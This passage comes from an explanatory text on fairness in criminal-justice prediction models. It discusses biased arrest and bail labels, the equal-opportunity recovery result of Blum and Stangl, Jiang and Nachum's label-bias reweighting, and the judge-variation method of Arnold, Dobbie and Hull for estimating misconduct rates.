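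A developer who calibrates a score to arrests, or equalises false positive rates measured by arrests, assumes that arrests accurately reflect offending. Demographic parity suits the opposite assumption, that arrests misstate how often each group offends. The model in the example satisfies demographic parity by flagging 280 people in each group. That is right if the groups offend equally often, but if police detected every offender, the model flags far too many people in group b.

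Neither assumption fits every kind of legal data. The Oakland survey supports "we're all equal" for drug use, but it gives no reason to assume equal rates of robbery.

### When equal opportunity recovers the best rule

A fairness requirement can improve accuracy when the training record is skewed, though it usually lowers accuracy by ruling out some of the models that training could otherwise choose. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves that, under certain conditions, training on biased data with an equal opportunity requirement finds the rule that is most accurate on unbiased data.

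Suppose there are two groups of defendants. Group A has 600 defendants, and their records are correct. Group B has 300, and clerks fail to note half of their appearances. The best possible rule for predicting court appearances is right 80% of the time and predicts that half of each group will appear.

| Rule | Recorded errors, a | Recorded errors, b | Recorded errors, total | True errors, total |
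|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule for both groups | 120 | 105 | 225 | 180 |
| Best rule for a, "won't appear" for all of b | 120 | 75 | 195 | 270 |
| "Won't appear" for everyone | 300 | 75 | 375 | 450 |

Ordinary training would predict that no one in group b will appear, because that gives the fewest recorded errors. This violates equal opportunity, since the true positive rate would be 80% in group a and zero in group b. To meet the requirement while still predicting no appearances in group b, the model would have to predict none in group a either, where the records are correct and doing so would add many errors. The best rule satisfies the requirement even on the faulty record. It correctly predicts 240 of the 300 recorded appearances in group a and 60 of the 75 in group b, which is 80% in each.

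When the only fault is mislabelled positive cases in group b, the method works if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

Here r is group b's share of the data, η is the error rate of the best rule, and ν is the share of group b's positive cases that have the wrong label. In the example, r is 1/3, η is 0.2 and ν is 0.5, so the left side is 0.33. If group b made up 80% of the defendants, the left side would be −0.04, and the trained model would predict that nobody appears. The method needs enough people with correct records to outweigh the errors.

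Equalised odds would have rejected the best rule in this example, because that rule's measured false positive rate is 20% in group a and 40% in group b. Demographic parity would lead to the best rule, which predicts that half of each group will appear, although Blum and Stangl describe demographic parity as inadequate for mislabelled cases. It fails if positive cases are missing from the data altogether. If half of the positive cases in group b were missing, a perfect rule would give a positive prediction to only a third of the remaining people in group b, compared with half of group a.

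Reweighting works for mislabelled cases or for missing ones, but it can fail when both occur. Suppose group b has 100 positive and 300 negative cases. Two-thirds of the negative cases go missing, and half of the positive ones are wrongly labelled negative. The data then contain 50 cases labelled positive out of 200, or 25%. If 25% of group a is also labelled positive, the developer sees no gap and does nothing about the wrong labels.

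The proof relies on strong assumptions: the groups have equal true base rates, the best rule is equally accurate for both, and the record of group a is correct. Blum and Stangl accept that equal base rates may be unrealistic in some settings, but point to crimes that groups commit at similar rates despite very different arrest rates. Knowledge of those similar rates has to come from outside the arrest record, like the knowledge the Oakland survey provided. The assumption about group a is harder to meet with arrest data, since police miss some offenders in every group.

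Errors must also be random among the positive cases in group b, and policing often breaks this condition. In the earlier arrest example, police caught 120 of group b's 300 offenders. Suppose they patrol mainly in a neighbourhood that the model treats as a sign of risk. They might catch 100 of the 210 offenders whom the model flags, but only 20 of the 90 whom it doesn't. The measured true positive rate would then be 83%, although the real rate is 70%. Lowering the measured rate to match group a's 70% would make the model miss a larger share of offenders in group b than in group a.

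*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extended the result to any distribution of data. The result still holds only if the most accurate rule is fair and robust on the true data and the amount of bias stays within certain limits. A developer who has only the biased record can't check whether that rule is fair.

### Weights that stand in for the missing labels

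Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, proved that weighting the examples in a biased record can correct for the bias without changing any labels. They assume that unbiased labels exist and satisfy the developer's chosen fairness measure, and that the people who wrote the record stayed as close to those labels as their bias allowed.

For demographic parity, this means bias multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor in every case from a group. If the factor is one half, someone who should have had an 80% chance of bail has a 67% chance, and someone who should have had a 30% chance has an 18% chance. A judge who is biased in theft cases but not in murder cases would not fit this pattern.

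The algorithm finds the weights by repeatedly training a model and measuring the gap between groups. If a group gets too few positive predictions, the algorithm gives more weight to that group's positive cases and less to its negative ones before training again. Kamiran and Calders' reweighing instead calculates the weights once from the counts in the data.

Jiang and Nachum tested the method on images of handwritten digits. They changed the labels of 20% of the training images to "2", then set the algorithm a target of labeling 10% of images "2", the true share. The corrected model classified 96.16% of the test digits correctly, compared with 88.18% for a model without the correction and 97.85% for one trained on the true labels.

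This is a good result, but the team had given the algorithm the right target. A developer working on bail doesn't know what share of each group should be released. The team's test on COMPAS data is less informative for the same reason. The method reduced the violation of demographic parity from 0.20 to 0.02, while the error rate rose from 31.5% to 35.4%. Some of the extra errors could be corrections of a biased record, but the test can't identify them because it scores predictions against that record.

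### What differences between judges reveal

Selective labels are often easier to deal with than label bias, because judges differ in how many people they release. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) used these differences to estimate how often jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended. The study covered 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, decided by 268 judges.

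The record alone leaves a wide range of possible misconduct rates. The rate for all white defendants would be 20.4% if none of those jailed would have committed misconduct, and 43.7% if all of them would have. For Black defendants, the range is 23.1% to 53.6%. Because the two ranges overlap, the record can't show which group has the higher rate.

New York assigns bail judges to shifts by rotation, so judges who work in the same courtroom at similar times see similar defendants. If one of these judges released everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be close to the rate for all defendants. No judge does this, but researchers can estimate the rate by extending the trend across real judges. If judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants have misconduct rates of 28%, 30% and 32% among those they release, a straight line gives 34% for a judge who releases everyone.

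Arnold and colleagues estimated misconduct rates of 33.8% for white defendants and 40.0% for Black defendants using a straight line, and 34.6% and 43.6% using a more flexible curve, so the size of the gap depends partly on the curve. Judges released white defendants more often than Black defendants by 6.8 percentage points overall, and by 4.2 points when Arnold and colleagues compared defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The 4.2-point gap would disappear only if the misconduct rate for Black defendants were 51.6%, which is close to the highest value that the record allows.

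The same method can test an algorithm. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull trained a model on released defendants, without race as an input. When set to release as many people as the judges did, the model recommended release for white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. An estimate based only on released defendants was 1.2 points lower, so selective labels hid only a small part of the disparity.

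The team also built a correction, which they describe in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024). An ordinary model gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 points higher than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Part of the reason was that Black defendants were more likely to have a past felony conviction, even when their potential for misconduct was the same. The correction adjusts each input before training:

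adjusted input = original input − Γ × G

G is 1 for Black defendants and 0 for white defendants. Γ is the average racial difference in that input among people with the same potential for misconduct. If Black defendants averaged 0.4 more past convictions in this comparison, the method would subtract 0.4 from every Black defendant's total.

The adjustment removed the disparity, and the new model's mean squared error (the average squared difference between prediction and outcome) was 12.1% lower than the ordinary model's. Arnold and colleagues call this a rare "free lunch". But the gain in accuracy came from correcting for selective labels, which on its own reduced the error by about 12.5% and hardly changed the disparity. Removing the disparity required a separate adjustment to the inputs, which made the model slightly less accurate.

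The method also needs each new defendant's race, which would probably trigger strict scrutiny in an American court. Arnold and colleagues say its legal standing is unclear. The version published in 2025 reports the same overall result of less discrimination and more accurate predictions.

Differences between judges don't correct errors in the arrest record. They let researchers estimate how often police would have arrested jailed defendants if judges had released them, but police might still arrest one group more often for the same conduct. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods could contribute to the difference in misconduct rates. Their corrected model gave similar results when they counted only missed court dates as misconduct, which avoids most of this problem.

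The method requires that cases reach decision-makers more or less at random and that researchers can observe the outcome for some people. Indian courts seem to meet the first condition, so researchers could try the method on bail decisions there if they could link them to records of who later returned to court.

### When the label is a judge's decision

This method suits bail decisions because judges have an aim that Arnold and colleagues call "narrow and measurable". Whether a defendant would return to court is a question of fact, even when nobody can observe the answer. A guilty verdict also depends on a fact, since the defendant either did what the prosecution alleges or didn't. But if courts gave defendants from group a 12 months in prison and defendants from group b 14 months for the same conduct, there would be no true sentence length for a survey to uncover.

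A developer could train a model to recommend 12, 13 or 14 months for everyone. Each choice would pass a counterfactual test, but with 100 defendants in each group, choosing 14 months would add 200 months of prison in total, and choosing 12 would remove 200. Shaffer's estimates for North Carolina showed how much this kind of choice can change the prison population.

Random assignment can show that one judge gives 16 months where another gives 10 for similar cases, but it can't show which judge is right. Averaging their sentences would make the result depend less on which judge is assigned, but it would keep any bias the judges share.

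Someone could still apply Blum and Stangl's method by treating "deserved a lenient sentence" as the hidden label. The assumption of equal base rates would then mean that the same share of each group deserved leniency. People can argue for that on legal or moral grounds, but they can't test it the way they can test a claim about drug use.

The law settles part of the question. If it forbids basing a longer sentence on race, the two groups should get the same sentence for the same conduct. But it usually allows a range of sentences, and all three options may fall within that range. A developer could ask a panel of experienced lawyers to re-decide a sample of past cases with names and other signs of race removed, and train the model on their answers. If the panel agreed on 12 months, the developer would have a defensible target. But if half chose 12 and half chose 14, a court or legislature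 would have to decide which sentence the model should recommend.
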